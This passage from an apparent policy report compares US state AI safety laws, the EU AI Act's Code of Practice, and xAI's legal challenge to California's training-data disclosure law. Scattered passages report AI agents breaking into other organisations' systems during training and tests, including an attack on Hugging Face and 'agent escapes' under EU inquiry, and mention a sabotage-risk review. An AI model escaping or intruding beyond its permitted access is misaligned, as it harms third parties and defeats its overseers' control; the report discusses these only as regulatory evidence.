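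Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains that most of the Illinois act applies from January 2027, but the audits start a year later. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York's legislature had also passed an audit requirement, but NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that it was dropped during months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry.

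An Illinois auditor could have examined the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute with access to the test results and the discussions behind OpenAI's decision. But the auditor checks only whether a company follows its own framework, so the audit has the same weakness as the certification of chemical plants. California took a gentler approach in September 2026, when Newsom signed two more laws, neither of which requires developers to hire an auditor. The California State Senate describes SB 813 as a voluntary framework for independent organizations that assess AI models. AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

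### Cost and paperwork

Opponents of state rules complain of duplicated work and higher costs. For SB 53, the cost argument is fairly weak. The heavier duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and a company can meet the reporting requirement with a system card it would have written anyway. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* notes that much of the law makes mandatory what major companies already claim to do. Anthropic endorsed the bill, although it would have preferred federal rules. Annual audits will cost more, but nobody will know how much until the first companies complete them.

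The same facts support the opposite complaint, that the law produces documents without making models safer. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told Nolan that SB 53 basically requires a company to adopt a safety plan of its choice and be honest about it. Wiener, who wrote both California bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. Calvin argues that SB 1047's audits could have helped prevent such incidents.

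The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (November 2026) defends the approach. It argues that legislators risk locking in rules that don't work if they act early and leaving the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for better choices. Because companies know most about their models, the law leaves the design of safeguards to them and has government verify their claims. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) similarly calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

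The Carnegie report's contributors know the subject well, and several joined organizations with a stake in it after finishing their work on the report. One writer now works at the Office of Emergency Services, another works at Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

Their argument justifies collecting evidence before writing stricter rules, but SB 53 relies much more on trust than on verification. The emergency office receives summaries and can review incident reports, but the act doesn't give it inspectors or the power to demand the test results behind a summary. The report says that California must strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. It also treats some basic matters as unsettled, including how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incoming reports. If the law is meant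 to generate evidence, its failure to capture the most revealing incident of its first year is a serious fault, though the legislature could fix it by changing a definition.

### Conflicting rules and federal law

Companies must now follow three state laws that mostly overlap so far but have different deadlines, regulators and penalties. A developer that reports an incident to New York within 72 hours can send much the same report to California, which allows 15 days, and one framework could satisfy several states. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) concludes that the three states have in effect created a national framework. Legislators estimate that the three states account for about 40% of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026), so few large developers could afford to avoid them all.

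The objection could become stronger. New York's office may write rules that diverge from California's, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. California's law addresses part of this problem by allowing the emergency office to accept a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least as strict, which companies could then follow instead. New York's act has a similar provision, according to Davis Polk.

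The federal government has tried to discourage state laws without replacing them. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state regulation of AI. The order's two main tools are Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. In Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026), Wiener called it "absurd" for Washington to do nothing about AI and tell the states to do nothing too.

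An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, but a court ruling or a federal law can override one. SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law preempts it. Two members of Congress have circulated a draft "Great American AI Act", under which the federal government would license the organizations that audit large developers. As of September 2026, the United States had no comprehensive federal AI law. Unless Congress or a court intervenes, New York's 72-hour deadline will apply from 1 January 2027 and Illinois's audit requirement from 1 January 2028.

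## The European Union's Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act has applied to makers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, five months before California's law took effect. Under Article 53, nearly all of them must document each model, give information about it to businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Article 55 adds duties for models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training compute passes 10^25 operations. Companies must test these models, assess and reduce their risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents.

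The Act states these duties in general terms, and the Code of Practice explains how a company can fulfil them. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published the voluntary Code in July 2025. Independent experts wrote it with comments from companies, academics and campaigners, so it is not industry-run.

### A voluntary code under a binding law

A company can choose whether to sign the Code, but it must comply with the AI Act either way. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) explains that signatories can show compliance by following the Code, which gives them less paperwork and more legal certainty. Companies that don't sign have to show compliance another way.

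Suppose the invented company Larkspur sells its model in Europe. The model used 20 times the threshold amount of compute, so Larkspur has to assess the model's risks. If Larkspur signs the Code, it writes the report the Code describes. Otherwise, it must persuade the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, that its own method is good enough.

A company that signs the Code can still be fined under the Act. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For Larkspur, with $800 million in revenue, 3% would be $24 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation.

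### Who signed

Kroet (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the code, including Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. By September 2026 the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed all three chapters, which cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral were among them. The large Chinese developers had not signed.

Meta refused to sign the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, calling the copyright rules an overreach and other parts harmful to innovation. It must therefore show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Google signed the whole Code but warned that requirements exposing trade secrets could hold back AI development in Europe.

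These objections don't apply very well to the safety documents. The Code lets companies keep most of them from the public, and the requirement for every company to publish one long document comes from the Act itself.

### What a signatory produces

| Document | AI Office | Business customers | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model documentation form | On request | The items marked for them | Nothing required |
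| Safety and security framework | In full, within five business days | Nothing extra | A summary, under certain conditions |
| Model report | In full, normally by the day of release | Nothing extra | A summary, under certain conditions |
| Serious-incident report | Within 2 to 15 days | Nothing required | Nothing required |
| Copyright policy | On request | Nothing extra | A summary is encouraged; facts about web crawlers are required |
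| Training-content summary | As published | As published | The whole document |

The *Model Documentation Form* shows which items are for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers, businesses that build products on the model. The AI Office can obtain the training compute to two significant figures, while national authorities can learn only its order of magnitude. Downstream providers get no compute figure, but they learn the model's approximate size, its intended uses and the kinds of source its data came from.

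The AI Office receives this form only if it asks for it, and it may request only items that are "strictly necessary" for its work. Under the Code's *Transparency Chapter*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, signatories are "encouraged to consider" releasing the information to the public. Outsiders may therefore still have to guess whether a model is above the compute threshold, even though a regulator can find out.

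In the safety and security framework, a company defines levels of risk and describes the safeguards it would need at each level. It must also estimate when it will build a model that exceeds the highest level it has reached. As in California, the company decides how much risk to accept.

Each new version of a framework must include a changelog that explains how and why it changed. Zhu found no published account of the 44 material changes in xAI's June 2026 revision. xAI had signed the safety chapter, so it had committed to explaining them to the AI Office, but outsiders can't tell whether it did.

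The model report contains the most safety detail. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* lists what it must include:

- a detailed argument that the model's risks are acceptable, and the conditions under which that argument would fail;
- all test results that bear on those risks, with the methods, the scoring and the effort made to draw out the model's abilities;
- at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant test;
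- how the company uses the model to develop or test other models;
- how it plans to develop the model over the next six months;
- any available reports from outside evaluators.

Several of these would fill gaps in public system cards. The first, for example, comes close to requiring the company to state what would change its mind. The random samples let an official see what a model did without relying on the company's choice of examples. But if a model misbehaves in 3% of test runs, the five samples have only a 14% chance of including a bad run, and an official would need about 100 for a 95% chance. The AI Office can ask for more samples.

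The rules on outside evaluators are also stricter than common practice. To count as independent, an evaluator must not depend on the company financially, and the company must not control its conclusions. Larkspur's testers would probably not qualify, because the company could edit their findings. A company may go without outside evaluators if it can't find qualified ones or if the model is similar to one it has already shown to be safe enough.

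The AI Office receives the model report without redactions, except those that national security law requires. A company acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends the main safety argument first. It must update the report at least every six months for its most capable models, unless little has changed or a stronger model is about to replace them.

The public gets much less. Signatories publish summaries of the framework and the model report only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They can remove material that would weaken their safeguards if published, as well as passages cut "to protect sensitive commercial information". They don't have to publish anything about a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. The company first judges whether publication is necessary, and it can easily conclude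 that telling the regulator is enough. California's duty to publish doesn't depend on necessity, so Europeans may learn more from the documents companies write for California than from those they write for the EU.

### Incident reports

Signatories must report a serious incident to the AI Office, and to national authorities where relevant. The deadline runs from when the company learns that its model was involved:

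- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights.

The company then sends an update every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. None of these reports has to be made public.

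This list fits the 2026 break-ins much better than California's narrow definition does. If the Hugging Face attack was a serious cybersecurity breach, OpenAI's first report was due by about 25 July, five days after the company worked out what its agents had done.

### The copyright policy

A signatory must write a copyright policy and follow it. Among other things, the policy must commit the company to respecting paywalls and obeying robots.txt, a file listing pages that web crawlers should not visit. Signatories are only "encouraged" to publish a summary of the policy, but they must publish information about their crawlers and give copyright holders a way to complain, according to the copyright chapter hosted by the Future of Life Institute. A publisher can therefore block a crawler by name but might not be able to see the rest of the policy.

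### The training-content summary

The training-content summary is the only detailed document the Act requires companies to publish. It applies to every general-purpose model on the European market, including free and open-source ones, whether or not the developer has signed the Code. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the format. Companies must post the summary on their websites by the time the model goes on the market.

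In the template, a company first gives the types of data, their approximate size, the languages and the date of the most recent material. For the size of text data, it ticks one of three boxes: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The middle box covers a ten-thousandfold range, and the top box would cover both a model trained on 11 trillion tokens and one trained on 100 trillion.

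The next part covers sources, and the amount of detail depends on how far the Commission thought each source involved trade secrets:

| Source | What the company must publish |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | The name of each large one, meaning more than 3% of the public data of its type |
| Data licensed from copyright holders | Whether it has such deals, and for what type of data |
| Other private datasets | The names if already publicly known, otherwise a general description |
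| Websites it scraped | The crawlers, the dates, the kinds of site, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content |
| Users' data | Whether it used their conversations with its AI, and which of its other services supplied data |
| Output of other AI models | The names of models on the market, and a description of any others |

Small companies can list the top 5% of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. In the last part, each company describes how it respected copyright holders' opt-outs and removed illegal material.

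Suppose Larkspur trained its model on 15 trillion tokens from a well-known public collection of web pages, its own crawler, a data broker, its chatbot's users and deals with three newspapers. In its summary, Larkspur would name the public collection and the crawler and list the most heavily scraped domains. It would disclose that it had licensed some text, but not from which newspapers or for how much, and it would describe the broker's data in general terms. Readers could not work out how much each source had contributed, because the template doesn't require those proportions.

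A news site's publisher could learn from the domain list that Larkspur had scraped the site, but not which articles it took. A novelist with a small website might not find it on the list, because companies can leave out 90% of domains. The Commission recommends that companies answer when such people ask, but they don't have to. Data bought from a broker is a bigger gap. A company may have to list a site that it scrapes itself or hires someone to scrape, but if it buys a private dataset that a broker had already scraped, a general description is apparently enough.

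The Commission defends its template by saying that the Act requires a summary that is comprehensive but not technically detailed, and requires the Commission to take account of trade secrets. Because the Commission set the level of detail, companies can't leave a required field blank just by claiming confidentiality. That is an improvement on Anthropic's 27 identical answers to the Transparency Index. But the summary is more useful to copyright holders than to people worried about safety. Companies don't have to say in it whether the training data overlapped with their capability tests or included dangerous biology.

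The AI Office may check that a company has filled in the template correctly, but it won't check whether the company used a particular work. Many models don't have a summary to check yet. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the AI Office wrote in August 2026 to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries or taken part in its informal talks on compliance. Some of them may not have been late, because models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027.

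The Commission has since acknowledged problems in putting the rule into effect. Slaughter and May's *EU Consults On Copyright Landscape In The Age Of Generative AI* (2026) describes a consultation whose options include independent audits and a presumption that a developer used a work unless the developer can prove otherwise. The Commission has not said which option it prefers.

### Enforcement since August 2026

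The AI Office's powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, as planned. A package of amendments, the AI Omnibus, postponed the separate rules for high-risk AI systems, which now start in December 2027, or in August 2028 for systems built into regulated products (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

The AI Office can demand documents, test models itself, order changes and impose fines. In extreme cases the Commission can restrict a model or have it withdrawn. The office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as the 24th, while Mondaq gives the 29th. Some requests covered copyright and training summaries, and others covered security, outside testing and how companies monitor models after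 release.

At first the Commission would not name the recipients. In October its digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, told dpa that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies (*KI-Angriffe*, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarizing a Euronews report, says the AI Office had found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed voluntarily to be insufficient.

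The office sent both companies more questions on 6 November. Virkkunen told ECO that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission lacked an overall picture (*Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). The Commission wanted to know how many incidents had occurred and which had happened in Europe. It had learned of some cases from the press.

KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) reports that the answers arrived on 24 November. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not fined either company.

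Any case would have to deal with the Act's exemptions for research. The agents broke into other systems during training and tests, so the companies could argue that the Act did not apply. The Commission could answer that Article 55 requires companies to assess risks that arise during development, and that the break-ins show they assessed them badly. The Code covers a model's whole life, including development before release, but it can't extend the Act. If the exemptions apply, the AI Office may have little power over the most serious incidents of 2026.

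### Does confidentiality make companies franker?

Companies have good reasons to tell a regulator things they would not publish. Competitors would benefit from a model report that includes plans for the next six months, and attackers from a full account of a safeguard's weaknesses. EU law obliges officials to protect trade secrets, and the Code states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. If companies had to publish every model report in full, they would probably write shorter and vaguer ones.

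The events of 2026 don't show that confidentiality has produced complete reports. Companies could tell the AI Office about incidents in private, but it still had to ask how many there were. Virkkunen offered a partial excuse, saying that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, which confidentiality can't fix. Outsiders also can't judge whether companies are franker in these reports than in their public system cards, because they can't read the reports.

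The public also has to rely on the AI Office's ability and willingness to act. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter recommended expanding the office's safety unit to 100 staff. The Commission is building its own secure test environments so that it doesn't rely only on companies' statements, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Politics may be a harder problem than staffing. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that President Trump threatened the EU with "a very big price" after it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law. If the Commission dropped a strong case against an American developer to avoid a trade dispute, the documents that could show the case's strength would be confidential.

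Outsiders have few ways to make the office act. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that the office's public complaints tool does not cover the duties of general-purpose model makers. Businesses that build on a model can complain through a separate channel. Employees and contractors can report anonymously, an improvement on California's new protections, which exclude contractors. A journalist who notices a missing training summary has no equivalent channel.

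The AI Office could at least publish whether each company delivered its model report on time and how many incident reports the office receives, without revealing trade secrets.

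## Trade-secret claims and xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

California's SB 53 and the European Union's Code of Practice both let companies remove trade secrets or sensitive commercial information from the safety documents they publish. Another California law, AB 2013, requires developers to publish a summary of their training data and has no such exemption. Elon Musk's company xAI has sued to stop the state from enforcing it.

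### What makes something a trade secret

Under both California and federal law, information is a trade secret if it is valuable because others don't know it and its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Companies don't register trade secrets. A company can mark any document "confidential," and a court will examine the claim only if someone challenges it.

*xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (Hattingh, 2026) points out that specific information, such as a recipe, qualifies as a trade secret more easily than a general description because a competitor can copy it directly. A developer that says it filters its data gives competitors almost nothing, but publishing the exact filtering rules might save them months of work.

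Companies often cite confidentiality when they withhold information, whether because a competitor might profit from it, an attacker might use it, or it might embarrass the company. The trade-secret test concerns the first reason. The table applies that test to six kinds of information a developer has. Courts have ruled on few of them, so the last column is a judgment about the probable result.

| Item | Use to a competitor | Use to an attacker | Embarrassment | Trade secret? |
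|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of training data sources | High for unusual sources, almost none for "the internet" | Some, for planting harmful data | High if the data is pirated or private | Often, if detailed |
| Training compute | Some | Very low | Low | Possibly, for an exact figure |
| Result of a dangerous-capability test | Low | Some, in choosing a model | High | Rarely |
| Test questions | High | High for questions about weapons | Low | Usually |
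| Known weakness in a safeguard | Some | Very high until fixed | High | Sometimes |
| Incident | Very low | Low once the flaw is fixed | Very high | Almost never |

Secrecy is easiest to justify for the test questions. They are expensive to write, and publishing them would spoil the test because later models might train on them.

A bad test result is harder to claim as a trade secret. Its secrecy is in a sense worth money to the company, since customers might leave if they saw it. But the law normally requires value that someone else could get by using the information, and a competitor can't build a better model from knowing that Larkspur, the invented company, scored badly on biology. The same goes for Larkspur's break-in at another firm. That firm also knows about it, so it isn't much of a secret unless the firm has agreed to keep quiet.

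A company has a strong reason to hide a weakness in a safeguard, but only until it fixes the weakness, whereas a good source of training data may stay valuable for years.

### What AB 2013 requires

Governor Newsom signed AB 2013 in September 2024, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI, meaning systems that create text, images or other content, if Californians can use them. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets on their websites. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), which reproduces much of the court's order, lists the 12 topics. They include:

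- the sources or owners of the datasets, and whether the developer bought or licensed them;
- how many data points they contain, which can be a general range, and of what types;
- whether they include copyrighted material or personal information;
- whether the developer cleaned or processed the data, and why;
- when the data was collected and when the developer first used it;
- whether the developer used synthetic data, which computers generate.

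According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), the law applies to systems released since the start of 2022, including free ones, and has no minimum company size. It therefore reaches many more companies than SB 53 does. It exempts systems used only for security, flying aircraft, or national defence.

AB 2013 does not assign anyone to check the summaries and sets no penalty of its own. LawAI expects the attorney general would have to enforce it through California's general unfair competition law. The state's justice department has requested money to monitor compliance, according to Popular AI.

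AB 2013 is mainly a consumer law, but training data also affects safety. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which supports the law, argues in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that removing certain training data is probably the best safeguard against misuse of a model for weapons of mass destruction, and that outsiders can't tell whether a company has removed it unless the company is open about its data. Hattingh adds that information about training data can help people judge whether the questions in a model's capability tests were in that data. A high-level summary would help only a little with either problem. A company could probably describe its data cleaning as a way to improve quality and safety without mentioning biology.

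### xAI's arguments and the state's answers

xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. On 16 January it asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop the state from enforcing the law against the company during the lawsuit. xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) makes three constitutional arguments.

xAI argues that California's training-data law violates the Fifth Amendment, which forbids government to take private property for public use without paying for it. The property xAI claims is trade secrets in the sources of its datasets, their sizes and its methods of cleaning them. In xAI's example, many developers get legal data from the courts' own websites, but one that also uses a less obvious source, such as the legal site Justia, may train a better model, and rivals that learned of the source would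 use it too. xAI says it protects this information with confidentiality agreements and with access that depends on an employee's role and expires after a set time.

These measures probably satisfy the second half of the trade-secret test. The first half depends on how much detail the state can demand. California replied that the law doesn't require companies to disclose trade secrets, according to MLex's *California opposes xAI's injunction against AI data disclosure law* (2026).

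xAI argues that the law takes its property in two ways. In the more ambitious version, forced disclosure is an outright seizure, like building a road across someone's land, because a secret that everyone knows is worth nothing. Hattingh knows of no case in which anyone has won this argument over a trade secret. In the more orthodox version, a court weighs the economic damage, the purpose of the law, and whether the owner could reasonably have expected to keep the information secret.

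The leading case on expectations is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, a 1984 Supreme Court decision about data that pesticide makers submitted to the EPA. The court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, which helps xAI. But it also held that Monsanto had no Fifth Amendment claim over data it submitted after 1978, because by then companies could know from the law what the EPA might disclose.

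xAI says it began investing in its data in early 2023 and had no reason to expect a law that a legislator introduced in January 2024. That is a fair point about Grok-1 and perhaps Grok-2, which it had released by August 2024. It is much weaker for Grok-3 and Grok-4, which came out in 2025, after Newsom had signed the law. Even for the early models, California had never promised to keep training data confidential, whereas the government had given Monsanto such a promise for some of its earlier data.

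xAI also cites a 2002 appeals court decision against a Massachusetts law on tobacco ingredients. That law required a list of ingredients for each brand, however, which is a good deal closer to a recipe than a high-level summary is.

The First Amendment protects a right not to speak. xAI argues that AB 2013 compels speech by forcing it to convey a message it would rather not, and that the law's exemptions for security, aircraft and defence favour some viewpoints over others. It says only competitors would benefit from the disclosures, because consumers care how a model performs and can do nothing with facts about datasets. California replied that the dataset summaries the law requires are factual information about a product.

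The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) filed a brief supporting the state, joined by 28 scholars and civil society groups. The brief compares the summary to a food ingredient label and notes that the law doesn't require companies to hand over datasets, algorithms or source code. It also lists people who could use the summaries, such as artists who want to know whether developers paid for training data and parents worried about datasets known to contain images of child abuse. Average users may never read a summary, but journalists and researchers can read it for them.

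xAI also argues that AB 2013 is too vague. The law doesn't define "dataset" or "data point", and xAI says it can't tell whether a high-level summary should be 100 words or 100 pages. According to PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets*, xAI asks in its complaint whether a developer could simply name "the Internet" as a source or must list particular websites. The state answered that the law gives enough guidance. This is xAI's most sympathetic argument, because the attorney general could have settled much of it by publishing an example. But it is hard to reconcile with the trade-secret claim, since xAI can't be sure it has to disclose a secret if it doesn't know what it has to disclose.

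### The ruling and the appeal

Judge Jesus Bernal denied the injunction on 4 March 2026, according to *Trade Secrets 2026* (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026), though some news reports gave the date as 5 March.

xAI won one preliminary point. The state had argued that the company had no right to sue because nobody was threatening it. Bernal disagreed, since xAI had published only a limited summary and the state would not rule out acting against it, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026).

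The judge accepted that datasets and details about them could hypothetically be trade secrets, but found xAI's property claim too general. xAI said in its complaint that many AI companies use overlapping datasets, and it did not allege that its own were unique or unusual in size, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's criticism of "generalizations and hypotheticals". A company has to describe a secret in order to protect it, but courts often let parties file such details under seal.

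The speech claim came closer to succeeding. Courts judge laws that compel speech by one of three standards:

- **Strict scrutiny**, which xAI wants, requires the state to have a compelling interest and a rule fitted tightly to it. Few laws survive this.
- **Intermediate scrutiny** requires a substantial interest that the law directly advances without going further than necessary.
- **The *Zauderer* standard**, named after a 1985 case, lets government require factual and uncontroversial statements about a product unless they are unjustified or unduly burdensome.

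Bernal decided that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between products, so he applied intermediate scrutiny. He wrote that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use the information. But he found a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on this claim, for instance by showing the summaries are of little use to consumers. On vagueness, he noted that the law lists its topics precisely and that xAI used the word "dataset" throughout its complaint without difficulty.

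The order leaves the main questions open. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses that the judge held only that xAI had not met the demanding standard for emergency relief, not that the law is constitutional.

xAI, now called SpaceXAI, appealed in March. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on 18 November 2026. Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported that the judges appeared sceptical of xAI and cited the court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. They had questions for the other side too. According to Popular AI, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not published a decision by 28 November. Bernal has paused the original case in the meantime, and the law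 remains in force.

Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports experts' concern that a broad ruling on speech in the appeal could undermine SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws, while a ruling on property or vagueness would threaten them less. Hattingh thinks these safety laws are more secure than AB 2013 because they exempt trade secrets and because preventing mass deaths is a more important purpose than informing consumers.

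The exemption addresses the property argument but not the speech argument. SB 53 also requires companies to describe how they judge and manage catastrophic risk, and those judgments are harder to call purely factual than the date a company collected its data. In 2024 the same appeals court applied strict scrutiny to a California law that made social media companies report on their content policies. A narrow win for California over training data might therefore leave its safety law open to a separate challenge.

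### What the companies published

OpenAI and Anthropic published summaries without suing. OpenAI's summary lists broad sources of data for all its systems together, including public material, data from partnerships, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It gives the start of collection as around 2018. Because the summary doesn't separate the systems, a reader can't find out what went into a particular model.

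xAI published its summary on 30 December 2025, the day after it sued. The summary takes up two pages at the back of the company's safety framework and, Popular AI reports, also names broad groups such as public internet data and third-party material. xAI told the court that it contains no trade secrets. It feared only that California would find it insufficient and demand more.

By early December no such demand appears to have been made public. Although the law has no trade-secret exemption, the summaries published under it contain no trade secrets. The Transparency Index had refused OpenAI a point for a very similar list of sources. An illustrator who wants to know whether Grok trained on a particular drawing can learn little from xAI's summary beyond a type of source and a range of dates.

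### Confidentiality claims for chemicals

Chemical law provides better evidence of how companies behave when they can claim secrecy freely, because the United States has tried both allowing and restricting such claims. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, manufacturers must tell the EPA about a new chemical before making it. For forty years they could mark most of this information as confidential without giving a reason at the time, and the claim lasted indefinitely unless the EPA challenged it.

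In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that about 95% of notices for new chemicals contained information the company claimed was confidential. A 1992 EPA study had found extensive problems with inappropriate claims. Yet the EPA was challenging only about 14 claims a year, and companies withdrew nearly all of those.

The EPA picked the 14 because they looked doubtful, so they can't be used to estimate what share of all claims was unjustified. A company might also drop a valid claim because defending it would cost more than the secret was worth. But if nearly every challenged company drops its claim, many claims presumably remained in place only because nobody had challenged them.

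Since Congress changed the rules in 2016, companies must justify most claims when they make them, and a claim generally expires after ten years unless the company renews it with a new justification. The EPA must review claims that hide a chemical's identity and at least a quarter of most other claims. Companies still don't have to justify claims for some kinds of information, such as manufacturing processes and customers' names.

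The EPA also had to review its old list of chemicals, which kept thousands of names secret. In 2019 it counted 40,655 chemicals still in use and could publish the names of 32,898 of them, or 81%. In 2021 it identified another 390 that it expected to move to the public list because companies had not maintained their secrecy claims. Requiring companies to act to keep names secret evidently made them give up some, but they still defended several thousand.

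Regulators that ask companies to justify secrecy also have to ask the right questions. In 2019 a federal appeals court ruled against the EPA because it had not asked companies whether a competitor could work out a chemical's identity by analysing the product, in which case secrecy would protect nothing. A regulator could ask AI companies the same kind of question, since anyone can discover some facts about a model, such as how recent its training data is, by questioning it.

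Since 1976, chemical law has also largely excluded health and safety studies from trade-secret protection, however valuable they are. Companies partly got around this by claiming the chemical's name as a secret, which left the public with a toxicity study of an unnamed substance. In 2010, the EPA announced that it would generally reject such claims. An AI law could similarly exclude the results of dangerous-capability tests from trade-secret protection while still protecting the test questions.

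### Ways to limit secrecy

The reasons that SB 53 requires for redactions are most useful if they are given for each passage and state the kind of harm disclosure would cause. The word "proprietary" could cover all three reasons for withholding text, including embarrassment. Larkspur would have trouble choosing either "a competitor could copy this" or "an attacker could use this" as the reason for omitting its paragraph about the break-in. But Larkspur would still write the explanation itself, and readers could not check it against the hidden text.

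Expiry dates don't depend on a company's honesty in the same way, because the company has to act to keep its secret. Ten years, the usual limit for chemicals, would be far too long for an AI model that its developer replaces within months. xAI objects that AB 2013 covers old models that few people still use, but the data used to train those models should matter least to competitors, unless the company has reused it in newer ones.

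Ranges work well for numbers. Larkspur could state that it trained its model with between 1 and 3 × 10^26 operations, which would show the public that SB 53 covers the model but reveal very little to a competitor. A range from 5 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^26 would hide whether the law covers the model, which is the fact outsiders most need. Ranges are also of little use for incident reports or safety arguments.

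The most powerful remedy is to let an outsider read everything, as courts routinely do. xAI cites orders that protected AI companies' training data during lawsuits as proof that such data is a trade secret. Judges often approve these orders without deciding whether the data is a trade secret, but the orders show that a company can let its opponents' lawyers examine sensitive material without publishing it. Opponents also have a reason to examine the material closely. In a copyright case against Meta, the plaintiffs pointed out that the company had identified only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period as training data. The judge said this seemed "rather fanciful", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*.

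METR did something similar for safety in October 2025, when it reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Anthropic removed some passages from the public version but let METR read the unredacted text and comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but not completely negligible, though it disagreed with parts of the argument.

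The public therefore learned that the conclusion had convinced someone who had read the missing passages, but not what those passages contained. Such a reviewer can also warn readers if a company has cut something merely because it was embarrassing. A stated reason or expiry date doesn't provide that warning. The arrangement still depended on Anthropic, which invited METR and decided what to show it. A company could end such reviews after one bad result, unless a law like Illinois's required them.

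### When a company can simply leave something out

All four remedies assume that a company has a duty to disclose the information to someone and must claim an exception to withhold it. A voluntary scheme imposes no such duty, so the company never has to make the claim. When xAI wanted to keep its data sources out of the public summary, it had to hire lawyers and describe its security measures to a federal court, and a judge called its argument too abstract. A developer that wants to withhold a section of its system card can delete it without showing that the information is valuable or has been kept secret, and no redaction mark tells readers that text was removed.

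Outside questionnaires partly fix this by revealing when a company withholds information. Anthropic's 27 identical replies to the Transparency Index at least showed that 27 answers existed and that the company had chosen not to give them. Larkspur's system card omits the break-in without indicating that anything was left out. If a journalist asked about it, Larkspur could call the matter confidential, and no court or regulator would have to decide whether it was.

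## The White House accord and the planned industry standards authority

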